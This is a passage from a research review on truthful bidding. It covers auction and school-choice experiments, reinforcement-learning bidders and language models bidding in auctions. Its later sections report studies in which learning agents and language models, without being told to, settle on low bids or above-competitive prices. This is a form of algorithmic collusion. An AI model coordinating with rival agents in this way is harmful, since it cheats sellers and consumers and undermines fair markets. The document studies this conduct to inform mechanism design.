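People may bid more truthfully in clock auctions than in sealed ones because they watch the price rise, because they decide at each price whether to stay, or because they see rivals quit. Only deciding at each price makes truthful bidding obviously dominant. To separate these explanations, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auction experiment and added formats between the sealed and clock auctions, with 66 to 72 people in each format.

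In their passive clock format, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise past them, without being able to act. The rules are the same as in a sealed auction, so truthful bidding is dominant but not obviously dominant. In another format, people made live decisions on the clock but couldn't see their rivals quit. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, reviews how much each change contributed to the total reduction in errors:

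| Change | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|
| From a sealed bid to a passive clock | About 50% |
| From a passive clock to live bidding | 12% (not statistically significant) |
| Seeing rivals quit during live bidding | Almost 40% |

These figures exclude the first three auctions. Live bidding, the only change that makes the best choice obvious in Li's sense, contributed the least. The passive clock gave people almost no new information, because everyone saw all the bids after each auction in every format. Yet it largely kept people from getting into the habit of overbidding. In the plain sealed auctions, about 40 percent of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with fewer than 20 percent in each of the other formats.

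Obviousness may matter more for beginners. In the first auction, bids were off by €12 to €15 on average in the sealed-bid formats and by €6 to €10 in those with live bidding. One round later, people who had watched a passive clock bid more accurately than the live bidders had in their first auction. Familiarity could explain the live bidders' early lead, since most people have seen an auction with rising prices. They had no such lead in the unfamiliar auctions with a random surcharge, but by then everyone had bid in ten ordinary auctions. Obviousness can therefore explain little of the results among people with some experience, and the experiment doesn't settle how much it helps someone who bids only once.

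Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch think that people discover the dominant strategy by watching what happens to their bids, rather than by looking for it. Zhang suggests instead that people compare neighbouring bids. Bids of $40 and $41 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is about $40, so a bidder can compare them by thinking about that case alone. Someone who keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid will end up at their true value. A clock draws attention to these comparisons one at a time, even if the bidder is only watching. As Zhang acknowledges, results from the passive clock can't distinguish this explanation from learning, because people saw the clock only after they had bid.

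Neither explanation accounts for the benefit of seeing rivals quit, which gives bidders no useful information when values are private. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that live bidders improved after auctions where a rival quit at a price close to their own value. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

### Can theory measure how simple a mechanism is?

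Li's definition divides mechanisms into those that are obviously strategy-proof and those that aren't. In *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Lea Nagel and Roberto Saitto instead rank all strategy-proof mechanisms by how much contingent reasoning people need to recognize their dominant strategy. This helps a designer who can't use an obviously strategy-proof mechanism choose the alternative that requires the least contingent reasoning.

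For example, Vickrey's pricing rule extends to auctions of several identical items. By this measure, the simplest way to produce the same result is an ascending auction that Lawrence Ausubel proposed in 2004. As the price rises, bidders state how many items they still want, and a bidder secures an item as soon as the others no longer want enough items to claim it.

Kagel and Levin used this design in the auctions for several items described earlier. Zhang notes that bids were closer to values when bidders could see others drop out, even though this weakens the theoretical guarantee, since truthful bidding is then best only if the others bid truthfully too. As with the single-item clock, what bidders saw affected their bids in a way that the theory of contingent reasoning doesn't explain.

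Zhang also gives two examples where the measure's results conflict with common sense. Suppose two people each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is best, because raising one's own number by one always adds one to the payoff. But the worst result of picking 10 is a payoff of 10, while picking 0 could bring 200, so 10 is not obviously dominant. Under Nagel and Saitto's measure, this game has the highest possible complexity for its size, while a Sudoku puzzle has the lowest because it involves no other players and no uncertainty. Zhang didn't test how people play the number game, but few people would call Sudoku easy. A measure of contingent reasoning doesn't capture other kinds of hard thinking that a mechanism can require, such as ranking a long list of options.

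### How deferred acceptance works

Many school systems and the American medical match use versions of deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Students submit ranked lists, and each school has its own order of priority among students. Suppose three schools have one place each:

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
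| Dana | North | South | West |
| Emil | South | North | West |
| Faye | North | West | South |

North's order of priority is Faye, Emil, Dana. South's is Dana, Emil, Faye. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Dana and Faye apply to North, and Emil applies to South. North provisionally keeps Faye and rejects Dana. South provisionally keeps Emil.
2. Dana applies to South. She has priority over Emil there, so South keeps her and rejects him.
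3. Emil applies to North, which keeps Faye and rejects him.
4. Emil applies to West, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a school, so all the places become final.

Dana lost nothing by trying North first, because South had accepted Emil only provisionally and she could still replace him. Under a procedure that makes each acceptance final immediately, Emil would have kept South and Dana would have ended up at West, so she would have done better to put South first. A student who confuses the two procedures therefore has a sensible reason to misreport.

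We can see why a truthful list is safe by holding the other students' lists fixed and asking which schools Dana could get. She would lose to Faye if she applied only to North, but she would get in if she applied only to South or only to West. These two schools are her "menu", and whatever list she submits, she gets the one she ranked higher. Dana can't change the menu, because it depends on the other students' lists and the schools' priorities. She also doesn't know which schools are on it, but if she ranks schools truthfully, she gets her favourite from any menu.

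Suppose Faye had put West first. North would then have been on Dana's menu, and Dana would have got it with a truthful list. If Dana had played safe by putting South first, she would have gone to South.

Zhang notes that deferred acceptance generally has no obviously strategy-proof version. A designer who wants its results therefore has to present it better or use a sequence of questions that falls short of Li's standard.

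### Lists, menus and turns in the laboratory

Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez ran an early school-choice experiment in 2006, and in 2021 Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler surveyed the many that followed. Misreporting is common in these experiments, and some strategy-proof procedures produce much more of it than others.

Inácio Bó and Hakimov (2024) tested whether it helps to ask for one choice at a time. In their procedure, each person sees a menu and picks an item. If somebody else takes priority for that item, the person picks again from a smaller menu. This is not obviously strategy-proof, because a pick can fail. Zhang reports the share of people who chose truthfully under this procedure, under ordinary lists and, where one exists, under an obviously strategy-proof version:

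| Rule | Ranked list | Repeated picks | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, simpler priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, more complex priorities | 35% | 55% | None exists |

In serial dictatorship, the rule from Li's prize game, people receive their favourite remaining item in order of priority. Repeated picks made people significantly more truthful under top trading cycles, the item-trading procedure described earlier, but the small gain under serial dictatorship could be chance. Taking turns to make final choices raised truthful play under serial dictatorship to 98 percent, so obviousness may have helped more there than in the auctions. But making a final choice from a visible set is also easier than ranking, and the table can't show which advantage mattered.

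Asking for more decisions also gives people more opportunities to make mistakes. Zhang describes a 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez on a rule for dividing a fixed amount among people who each have a favourite share. In an obviously strategy-proof version, participants decided at each step whether to stop or let their share move by another unit. Individual decisions were right more often than single reports, but the final division was not. The experimenters blame accumulated mistakes.

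Subjects in school-choice experiments may report truthfully without understanding the procedure. Guillen and Veszteg (2019) asked whether people tell the truth because they understand it or because the truth is a focal point, an answer that stands out. Subjects typically see a table of what each school is worth to them, and someone who doesn't understand the procedure can still rank the schools by those values. Laboratory rates of truth-telling may therefore overstate how many people know why honesty is best.

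### Explaining the procedure and explaining why honesty pays

Based on the menu argument, describing the menu may be a better way to explain deferred acceptance than the traditional description of its steps. Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas compared the two descriptions. They also compared a plain statement that honesty is best with a menu version of that statement. They measured separately whether participants understood the procedure, whether participants understood that truthful ranking was best, and how participants ranked.

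Many participants learned to work out the procedure's results without seeing that they should rank truthfully. This is evidence against the idea that misreporting comes only from misreading the rules. The menu version of the statement about honesty was significantly better than the other descriptions at conveying that people should rank truthfully, but it changed their rankings only slightly on average.

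Participants who understood the point well ranked truthfully at very high rates. That suggests better teaching could work if it reached enough people, but able or careful participants might have ranked truthfully with any description.

A second-price auction can also be described as a menu. The highest rival bid sets a price, and the bidder gets the item at that price if their bid is higher. Zhang reports that bidders were no more truthful when Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas described the auction this way.

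Katuščák and Kittsteiner had more success with top trading cycles. In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, they told participants that each person was guaranteed the best available option according to their own report, and that only other people's reports determined which options were available. This simpler explanation increased truthful reporting. The results may differ because list-based top trading cycles leaves more room for improvement, as the rates in Bó and Hakimov's experiment suggest.

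People might also need answers to their own questions rather than better standard instructions. *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*, a registered trial, gives some participants a chatbot that can explain the instructions but can't recommend a ranking or reveal that honesty is best. Some participants face ordinary deferred acceptance, and others face a reversed version in which the dominant strategy is to submit their preferences in reverse order. People who copy the order they see will do well only in the ordinary version, so if the chatbot improves choices in both, it has probably improved understanding. The registry entry has no results yet.

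### When the ranking itself is difficult

In most experiments, subjects know their preferences and only have to report them, whereas real applicants may have to compare hundreds of combinations of university, subject and tuition fee. *Complexity Beyond Incentives* (Hakimov and Khanna, 2025) studied this difficulty with 810 students in Wuhan. Each market had 27 students and 27 programmes, one for each combination of three universities, three fields and three tuition levels. Each student had a formula that weighted these features and an on-screen calculator that gave the score of any programme. Students received 160 yuan for the programme with the highest score, 155 for the next, and so on down to 30.

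Most groups used serial dictatorship, with priority based on randomly assigned exam marks. One group submitted a full ranked list of 27 programmes. Others ranked universities, fields and tuition levels separately, and a computer combined the three rankings. The computer either put university first, then field, then tuition, or used weights the students chose. Another group chose programmes one student at a time, when each student's turn came. A comparison group ranked all 27 programmes and earned money for accuracy alone, without any allocation.

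The table shows how often students' reports or choices picked out the best programme still available at their turn. Hakimov and Khanna simulated the turns for the comparison group.

| Task | University matters far more than the rest | Features count about equally | University and tuition interact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, paid for accuracy | 92% | 68% | 70% | 77% |
| Full list | 64% | 50% | 54% | 56% |
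| Separate rankings with weights | 58% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Separate rankings, university first | 65% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Choosing in turn | 92% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

Even students with no reason to misreport often failed to rank the programmes correctly, especially when they had to weigh several features. Misreporting in a real match may therefore include errors unrelated to the match's incentives.

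Accuracy fell by another 21 percentage points when the same kind of list determined who got which programme. Hakimov and Khanna attribute this to strategic considerations, such as misperceived incentives. Some of the drop may instead reflect differences in effort. The comparison group earned more for every pair of programmes they put in the right order. When the list determined places, a student who knew their exam mark could reasonably decide that parts of it hardly mattered, and might guess wrong about which parts.

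The shorter forms didn't help. When students cared far more about the university than anything else, ranking universities first matched their preferences exactly, but still didn't significantly improve on a full list. It did more harm when students cared about several features, because it prevented them from expressing their preferences. This matters in China, where 23 of 31 provinces still used a similar form in January 2025, on which applicants ranked universities and then subjects within each one.

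Choosing in turn worked best and even beat the comparison group overall. Better incentives can't explain its advantage over that group, which had no strategic problem to solve. The students who chose in turn usually had fewer programmes to compare. When more than 25 were left, they picked the best one less often than the comparison group ranked it first. Some of the benefit that economists attribute to obvious strategy-proofness may therefore come from having fewer options to compare.

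### High stakes and official advice

Laboratory subjects may misreport because the sums at stake are too small to make them try hard. The American medical match is a better test of whether people take more care when it matters, since it determines where doctors start their careers. Its organizers prominently advise applicants to rank jobs in order of preference. This advice was wrong when the match used a version of deferred acceptance in which hospitals made the offers. Applicants now propose, so the advice is correct for practical purposes, although special rules for couples leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that an applicant could gain by misreporting.

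Even so, Li reports that 17 percent of applicants in a survey by Alex Rees-Jones said they had submitted an untruthful list. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek then recruited medical students who had just been through the match and paid them to take part in an experiment with the same algorithm, and 23 percent misreported.

These applicants were well educated, had received correct advice and had recently used the procedure for one of the most important decisions of their lives. The results make it hard to blame misreporting on small payments alone. But they don't show that stakes have no effect, because nobody has randomly assigned stakes as high as a medical career, and the two rates were measured differently. The 17 percent relies on what applicants remembered and were willing to admit, while the experimenters could check the 23 percent directly.

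Advice also works only if people believe it. An applicant may suspect that the organizers want honest lists for their own purposes, or may hear different advice from friends and teachers. Li points out that a mechanism people can check for themselves avoids this problem.

Some applicants in the Israeli match for graduate psychology degrees and the Hungarian system for undergraduate degrees rank a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. These errors, mentioned at the start of this report, are field evidence that doesn't depend on what applicants admit.

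Several explanations for false reports fit this behaviour. An applicant may misunderstand the rules and think that asking for money reduces the chance of admission. Another may want to avoid the disappointment of missing a scholarship they had ranked first. Hakimov and Khanna cite several models of this kind, in which people care about more than the place they receive. A third may be certain that the scholarship is out of reach.

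### Are these errors costless?

An applicant who has no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by ranking it low. In the earlier example, Dana would still have gone to South if she had put South first or left North off her list. As in a second-price auction, a false report often leads to the same result as a true one. If most false reports are of this kind, the mechanism still works as intended, even though people may not understand it.

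Some field evidence fits this argument. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that Israeli applicants with poor grades were more likely to submit lists that were clearly worse than an alternative. These applicants probably had the least chance of a scholarship, and so the least to lose. But people with poor grades may also find the procedure harder to understand, and the lists alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

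Hakimov and Khanna avoided this problem by assigning exam marks at random. When students submitted full lists, those with the highest marks got the best available programme about 77 percent of the time and those with the lowest about 70 percent. Students with marks between 31 and 70 did so only 44 to 50 percent of the time. A student with a very high mark needs to get only the top of the list right, and one with a very low mark has few programmes left to compare, but many parts of the list could matter for a student with a middling mark.

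This measure counts only errors that changed the student's place. Across all marks, errors caused 44 percent of students with full lists to miss the best programme they could have had, though the loss in earnings was often small. Misreporting under full lists reduced the group's total earnings by about 9 percent, compared with 6 percent in the simulated markets based on the comparison group's rankings and 2 percent when students chose in turn.

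Bó and Hakimov's results more strongly support the argument that errors are harmless. Under serial dictatorship, people reported truthfully far less often with repeated picks than with the obviously strategy-proof version, but they ended up with items they liked just as much, so most of the remaining errors must have been harmless. A designer who cares only about who gets what could reasonably ignore these errors, but they could mislead a researcher who uses the lists to learn which schools families prefer, because an applicant who leaves out an unreachable school looks the same as one who dislikes it.

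If people skip places because they think they have no chance, learning their chances should change what they report. The registered trial *Opaque Admissions*, scheduled to run from October 2026 to October 2027, will give some participants the admission thresholds of previous years. Another group will also receive a menu explanation that advises against moving a favourite down the list. If the thresholds make people skip more places and the explanation reverses this, the skipping probably came from a misunderstanding. If people keep leaving out only the places they could never get, the skipping was probably a harmless shortcut.

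## Do agents trained by reward learn to bid truthfully?

A student who leaves a school they could not get into off their list loses nothing, so the result gives them no reason to list it next time. Software that learns from rewards can have the same problem. It is not given the rules and is trained only to maximize profit, so if it keeps bidding falsely, the cause must be the payoffs it receives and how it learns from them. That makes it a good test of whether false reports persist because feedback is too weak.

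### Two ways of learning from payoffs

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps an estimate *Q*(*b*) of what each possible bid *b* is worth. After bidding *b* and earning a profit of *r*, the agent replaces that estimate with

(1 − α)*Q*(*b*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*],

where max *Q* is the highest of its current estimates. The learning rate α controls how far the latest result moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on future profits. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but now and then it tries one at random. Against rivals who never change, it eventually finds its best reply. But as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out, treating rivals as part of a fixed environment stops being valid when they are learning too.

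The multiplicative-weights algorithm gives each bid a weight and chooses bids with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each auction, it works out the profit *u*(*b*) that every bid would have earned, including those it didn't make, and multiplies each weight by

1 + η*u*(*b*),

where η is a small positive number. This is a no-regret learner, which means that in the long run its average profit is at least about as high as that of the best single fixed bid in hindsight.

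Suppose an agent with a value of $20 can bid $0, $10 or $20 in a second-price auction, and η is 0.02. Its rival bids $15, then $5, and then $30 in every later auction:

| Rival's bid | Weight of $0 | Weight of $10 | Weight of $20 (truthful) | Chance of bidding truthfully next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first auction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| $15 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 35% |
| $5 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 38% |
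| $30, a million times | 1 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 38% |

The truthful bid gained weight in the first two auctions, where it would have earned $5 and then $15. Against a bid of $30, all three bids earn zero, so the weights stop changing. After a million losses, the agent still bids its true value only 38 percent of the time, and its average bid is about $11. A Q-learner would do no better, because every loss moves its estimate for the losing bid towards zero, until all three estimates are near zero.

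### What happens when the losing agent stops learning

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated repeated second-price auctions between two multiplicative-weights agents with fixed values of 1 and 0.5. Over five million auctions, the agent with the higher value won almost every time but paid only about 0.27, compared with the 0.5 it would have paid if both had bid truthfully. The price was lower because the losing agent's bid sets it, and that agent loses nothing by bidding below its value.

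They also proved that the price stays too low however long the agents play. For the low-value agent, bidding 0.5 is never worse than bidding less, so it keeps making that bid at least as often as it did at the start. The high-value agent's bids of 0.5 or less therefore keep losing auctions it could have won at a profit, and it soon stops making them. From then on the low-value agent earns zero whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing. Every bid above 0.5 wins at the same price, so the high-value agent spreads its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1 instead of settling on its true value.

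The object still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller gets little more than half of what the theory predicts. A long period of random bidding first would prevent this shortfall. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with a 2020 paper by Zhe Feng and colleagues, in which agents that began by bidding randomly did reach their dominant strategies. When the stronger rival bids randomly, the weaker agent has many chances to win and so to learn which bids are worth making.

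### Misreporting to one's own agent

Advertisers typically tell a software agent what a click is worth to them and let it bid for them. Even in a strategy-proof auction, a user can gain by lying to their own agent. Suppose a user with a true value of 0.4 faces a rival who has honestly reported 0.5. If the user is honest too, their agent will always lose. If they report a value of 1, their agent will win at an average price of about 0.27, and they will gain about 0.13 per auction.

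A bigger lie works even better. An agent with a very high reported value seldom bids below 0.5, even at the start, so the rival's agent has few chances to learn that higher bids are more profitable. The price then falls towards half of the rival's reported value. The trick fails if the rival's reported value is too high, because half of it could be more than the item is worth to the user. Kolumbus and Nisan put the limit on the rival's reported value at somewhat less than twice the user's own value.

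In a first-price auction, users gain nothing by misreporting their values to their agents. The winner pays its own bid, so the high-value agent keeps lowering its bid toward its rival's. When it bids too low, the other agent wins and starts learning again. With values of 1 and 0.5, the price settles near 0.5, the same price as in a second-price auction with truthful bidders.

The proof assumes two bidders with fixed values who are "mean-based", which means that they hardly ever make a bid that has done clearly worse on average than another. It also assumes that play settles into a stable pattern, although Kolumbus and Nisan suspect that this is unnecessary for multiplicative weights.

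Agents can have no regret and still bid well below their values. Suppose two agents with values of 1 always bid the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.271 per auction. No fixed bid would have earned more than 0.27, so neither agent has any regret, but the seller receives only 0.46 on average instead of about 1. Mean-based agents can't keep bidding this way, because a bid of 0.01 has a better record than a bid of 0. It does equally well against the three higher bids and wins outright against 0.

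A stricter test, "no swap regret", also rules out this pattern. An agent passes if it couldn't have earned more by replacing every instance of one bid with another. Here, replacing 0 with 0.01 would have nearly doubled the profit in those auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan note that when agents with no swap regret play each other, their average play approaches the second-price outcome, and *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) studies what sellers earn from such agents.

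The advantage of first-price rules disappears when a website sells two advertising slots at once. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model of such an auction, which fits their simulations well, one of two users with the same true value ends up overstating it as much as possible, while the other reports about 54 percent of it. Together the users keep 89 percent of the total value. The seller gets 11 percent, compared with 31 percent if both users had been honest.

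Users can do more damage if their agents can pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) show that users of no-regret agents generally have a reason to allow such payments. In second-price auctions, the seller's revenue can vanish. A losing agent earns nothing from any of its bids, so even a tiny payment for bidding zero can change what it learns. In first-price auctions with two bidders, revenue is low but stays above zero.

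### Q-learners that keep bids low together

Q-learners can also learn to bid far below equilibrium in first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two of them bid for an object worth 1 to both. The possible bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the only equilibrium of a single auction was for both to bid 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Average revenue at the end was 0.95 in second-price auctions, as predicted, but 0.24 in first-price auctions.

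This is consistent with the low second-price revenue that Kolumbus and Nisan found. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents had equal values, so a losing agent could always win at a profit by bidding more. When values differ, the agent with the lower value can't do that once its rival bids above that value.

The low first-price bids come from out-of-date estimates. Suppose both agents bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches. The other now keeps losing and eventually switches to 0.35 too. They split the wins again, but each now earns only 0.325. Neither has bid 0.30 for a while, so each agent's estimate for that bid still reflects the time when both were using it, which makes 0.30 look better than 0.35. Both agents eventually go back. In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids its rival earns the same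 however far above it bids, so it has no reason to stay close to the old bid. The rival then has to bid much higher to catch up.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. One was that the second-price auction is easier to learn because it has a dominant strategy. They removed the dominant strategy by having the winner pay a mixture of the two highest bids, but the agents still bid competitively when the second-highest bid had most of the weight. Another explanation was that the agents start with poor bids. When both agents started at 0.40, they moved away from that bid in the second-price auction but not in the first-price one. Finally, when the researchers made the agents try low bids more often, bids ended up below equilibrium in both formats, as one would expect if the pull towards low bids is what matters.

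Telling the agents the lowest bid that would have won makes first-price auctions almost fully competitive, because each agent can then update its estimate of what every bid would earn. When its rival bids 0.35, an agent learns that 0.30 would now earn nothing, so it has no reason to return to that bid. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019. In the experiment by Neugebauer and Selten described earlier, people who learned the winning bid after losing also bid more.

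A larger set of simulations gives less clear results. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023; latest version March 2026) varied ten features at once over 1,024 runs, with all values again fixed at 1. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Truthful bidding would have raised the second-price figure to 1, so these agents didn't reliably learn it. Having four bidders instead of two raised revenue by 21 percent.

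Agents that updated every bid also produced about 0.07 less revenue than those that updated only the bid they had made, which is the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found. The range of bids may be part of the reason. Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the highest bid below the object's value, so winning always earned something. Rawat typically allowed bids up to the value, and against a rival who bids 1, every bid earns zero, so the extra information can't help an agent choose between them.

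Rawat also tested other kinds of bidding software. First-price auctions brought in less revenue than second-price ones when the bidders were contextual bandits, which predict each bid's profit from information such as the agent's current signal of the item's value. First-price auctions brought in more revenue when the bidders were budget-pacing agents, which scale their bids to make a budget last. Rawat notes that major advertising platforms mostly use budget-pacing software, so results about Q-learners may be a poor guide to those markets.

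### Do the algorithms collude or just explore badly?

In the best-known work on this question, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that Q-learners acting as competing sellers kept prices above the competitive level. These agents could react to past prices, and they learned to punish a rival who undercut them and then return to high prices. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders kept their bids low even though they couldn't have learned such a strategy, because they had no memory of past auctions except their estimates.

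Rawat's review describes several versions of the criticism that some apparent collusion is just poor learning. Calvano and colleagues themselves later distinguished real collusion from cases where agents charge high prices because they explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Karsten Hansen and colleagues produced high prices with algorithms whose price experiments happened to coincide. John Asker and colleagues found that agents competed prices down to cost if they updated their estimates for every price, but not if they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged.

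Too little exploration explains part of this, but exploring slightly more isn't always enough. Banchio and Skrzypacz had their agents bid at random one time in a thousand throughout 100 million auctions, and bids still stayed low most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, examined the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if neither defects than if both do. In one version, Q-learners had to act at random about 70 percent of the time before they were sure to learn to defect. Agents can therefore fail to learn a strategy even when it is dominant, as defecting is here.

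Banchio and Mantegazza found a similar failure with second-price rules. Two simulated advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on, and software then bid their true values for them. Two of the keywords were the advertisers' own brand names, and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three was a dominant strategy. But in 18 of 50 simulations, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which doubled their profits from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. An auctioneer who checked only whether the bids were truthful would not have detected the problem.

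They also proved that an agent learns its dominant strategy if it updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate and its rivals keep trying every action at least occasionally. A designer can help with the first condition by telling each agent, after the auction, what it could have had by reporting differently. This is the menu from the school choice experiments, given as feedback instead of as an explanation. In a single-item auction, this feedback is just the lowest bid that would have won.

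The second condition explains why full information didn't help Kolumbus and Nisan's losing agent. The agent calculated what every bid would have earned, but its rival had stopped making the low bids against which a truthful bid would have been profitable.

### Language models in repeated auctions

Low bids can also arise without Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices as competing sellers. The models soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly changed how much more they charged.

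The same researchers then ran Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction with two language models that valued the item equally, and found that the models' bids could stay low there too. After each round, the models learned whether they had won and what the lowest winning bid would have been. That information had made Q-learners compete, but a language model that reads a record of earlier rounds can consider how its rival might react to a higher bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz had warned that revealing more about bids could backfire with agents that remember past auctions, because they could coordinate more easily.

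### Where learning does reach equilibrium

Other methods have been much more successful. In 2021, Martin Bichler and colleagues trained neural networks to turn a bidder's value into a bid, adjusting them in small steps that raised expected profit against copies of themselves. In many standard auctions, the resulting bids came close to the known equilibrium. However, the training drew new values every time, so no bidder always lost. The method was also a way to compute an equilibrium, and one researcher controlled all the bidders, whereas rival companies would each train their own software.

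Researchers are still working out why such methods succeed. In 2024, Mete Şeref Ahunbay and Bichler proved that no-regret learners approach the equilibrium of all-pay auctions, in which losers pay their bids too. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) explains that the same argument fails for first-price auctions with some distributions of values, because learners can have no regret and still be far from equilibrium. It therefore proposes a narrower equilibrium concept to explain why agents that gradually adjust their bids towards higher profit converge anyway. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) approaches the problem by eliminating strategies one after another.

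The most recent of these results, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026), guarantees that the agents' final strategies, and not only their averages, converge in a family of bidding and pricing games. But the guarantee covers only specified forms of learning in which all players change in the same way. It does not cover agents that learn independently, with different starting points, learning rates or random errors. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees once an agent uses something more complex than a table of estimates.

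### Rare feedback and no feedback

The agent in the first example would learn to bid truthfully if its rival bid $15 instead of $30 in one of every hundred auctions. Each of those auctions would increase the weight of the truthful bid by 10 percent and leave the other bids' weights unchanged. After 54 of them, or about 5,400 auctions in all, the agent would bid truthfully 99 percent of the time. A person in a 30-round experiment might never see an auction in which the rival bids $15.

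The weak-feedback explanation therefore applies more narrowly to learning agents. Rare feedback only delays their learning, and software can make up for the delay by playing more auctions. But more auctions don't help if a false bid never reduces an agent's payoff. In real markets, where values and rivals change from one auction to the next, a complete lack of feedback is probably less common than in these simulations. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller to lose less there, but they aren't sure the losses would be small.

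More practice also fails to correct bidding errors when each agent's feedback depends on the other's mistakes. The Q-learners in first-price auctions had plenty of feedback, and their profits did change with their bids. But each agent's estimates were based on how its rival used to bid, and the resulting errors raised both agents' profits, whereas people lose money by overbidding.

Kolumbus and Nisan didn't allow their agents to bid above the reported value, so their simulations can't show whether software would overbid as people do. But the multiplicative-weights rule has no built-in bias toward high bids. It reduces the weight of an overbid whenever the bid would have lost money, and leaves the weight unchanged when the bid would have made no difference. An agent using this rule might keep overbidding where it is harmless, but it would gradually stop making the money-losing overbids that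 many people in the laboratory continued to make.

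## Do language models repeat the human mistakes?

The agents in the previous section learned about auctions only from the profits they earned. A language model reads the rules before it bids, as a human subject does, and it has already trained on text in which people haggle, shade their bids and prove theorems about auctions.

If a model then bids falsely, it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text, in which case its errors should look like theirs. The task may also be hard for it in the way it is hard for people. If so, it should bid better when the cases are easier to compare. Later training may matter too. Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering, and if that training makes the difference, these models should bid truthfully where others don't.

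### Five models in seven kinds of auction

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models with people in seven kinds of auction. The figures below come from the September 2026 revision. Three of the models are large and answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one is a reasoning model (GPT-5-mini), and one is a much smaller model that anyone can download (Llama-3-8B).

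Three copies of one model bid against each other. Each copy received the rules, its own valuation and an instruction to maximize its expected profit, then wrote a short plan and a bid. Most auctions were one-offs.

The researchers scored every kind of auction on the same scale. If *b* is a bid and *b*₀ is the bid that theory recommends, the score is

100 × (average of |*b* − *b*₀|) / (average of *b*₀).

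Values in the basic auctions ran from $0 to $49. In a second-price auction, *b*₀ is the bidder's value, which averages $24.50, so a score of 10 means bids are off by $2.45 on average. In a first-price auction with three bidders, *b*₀ is two-thirds of the value, so the same score means bids are off by $1.63 on average.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
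| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, linked private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private values | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
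| Clock, rivals' exits shown | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

Linked values have a part that all three bidders share, so a bidder with a high value can expect rivals to have high values too. The clock auctions also used linked values. A dash means fewer than ten usable bids. GPT-5-mini has no usable bids in the clock auctions because it stated the dominant strategy instead of going through the prices one by one.

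The models' errors differ from people's in size and often in direction. No model came within the plausible human range in more than two of the five auctions with private values. When people misstated their value in the basic second-price auction, they bid too high about 92 percent of the time. Among the models' bids that were more than 2 percent away from value, 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, and only Claude's were mostly too high.

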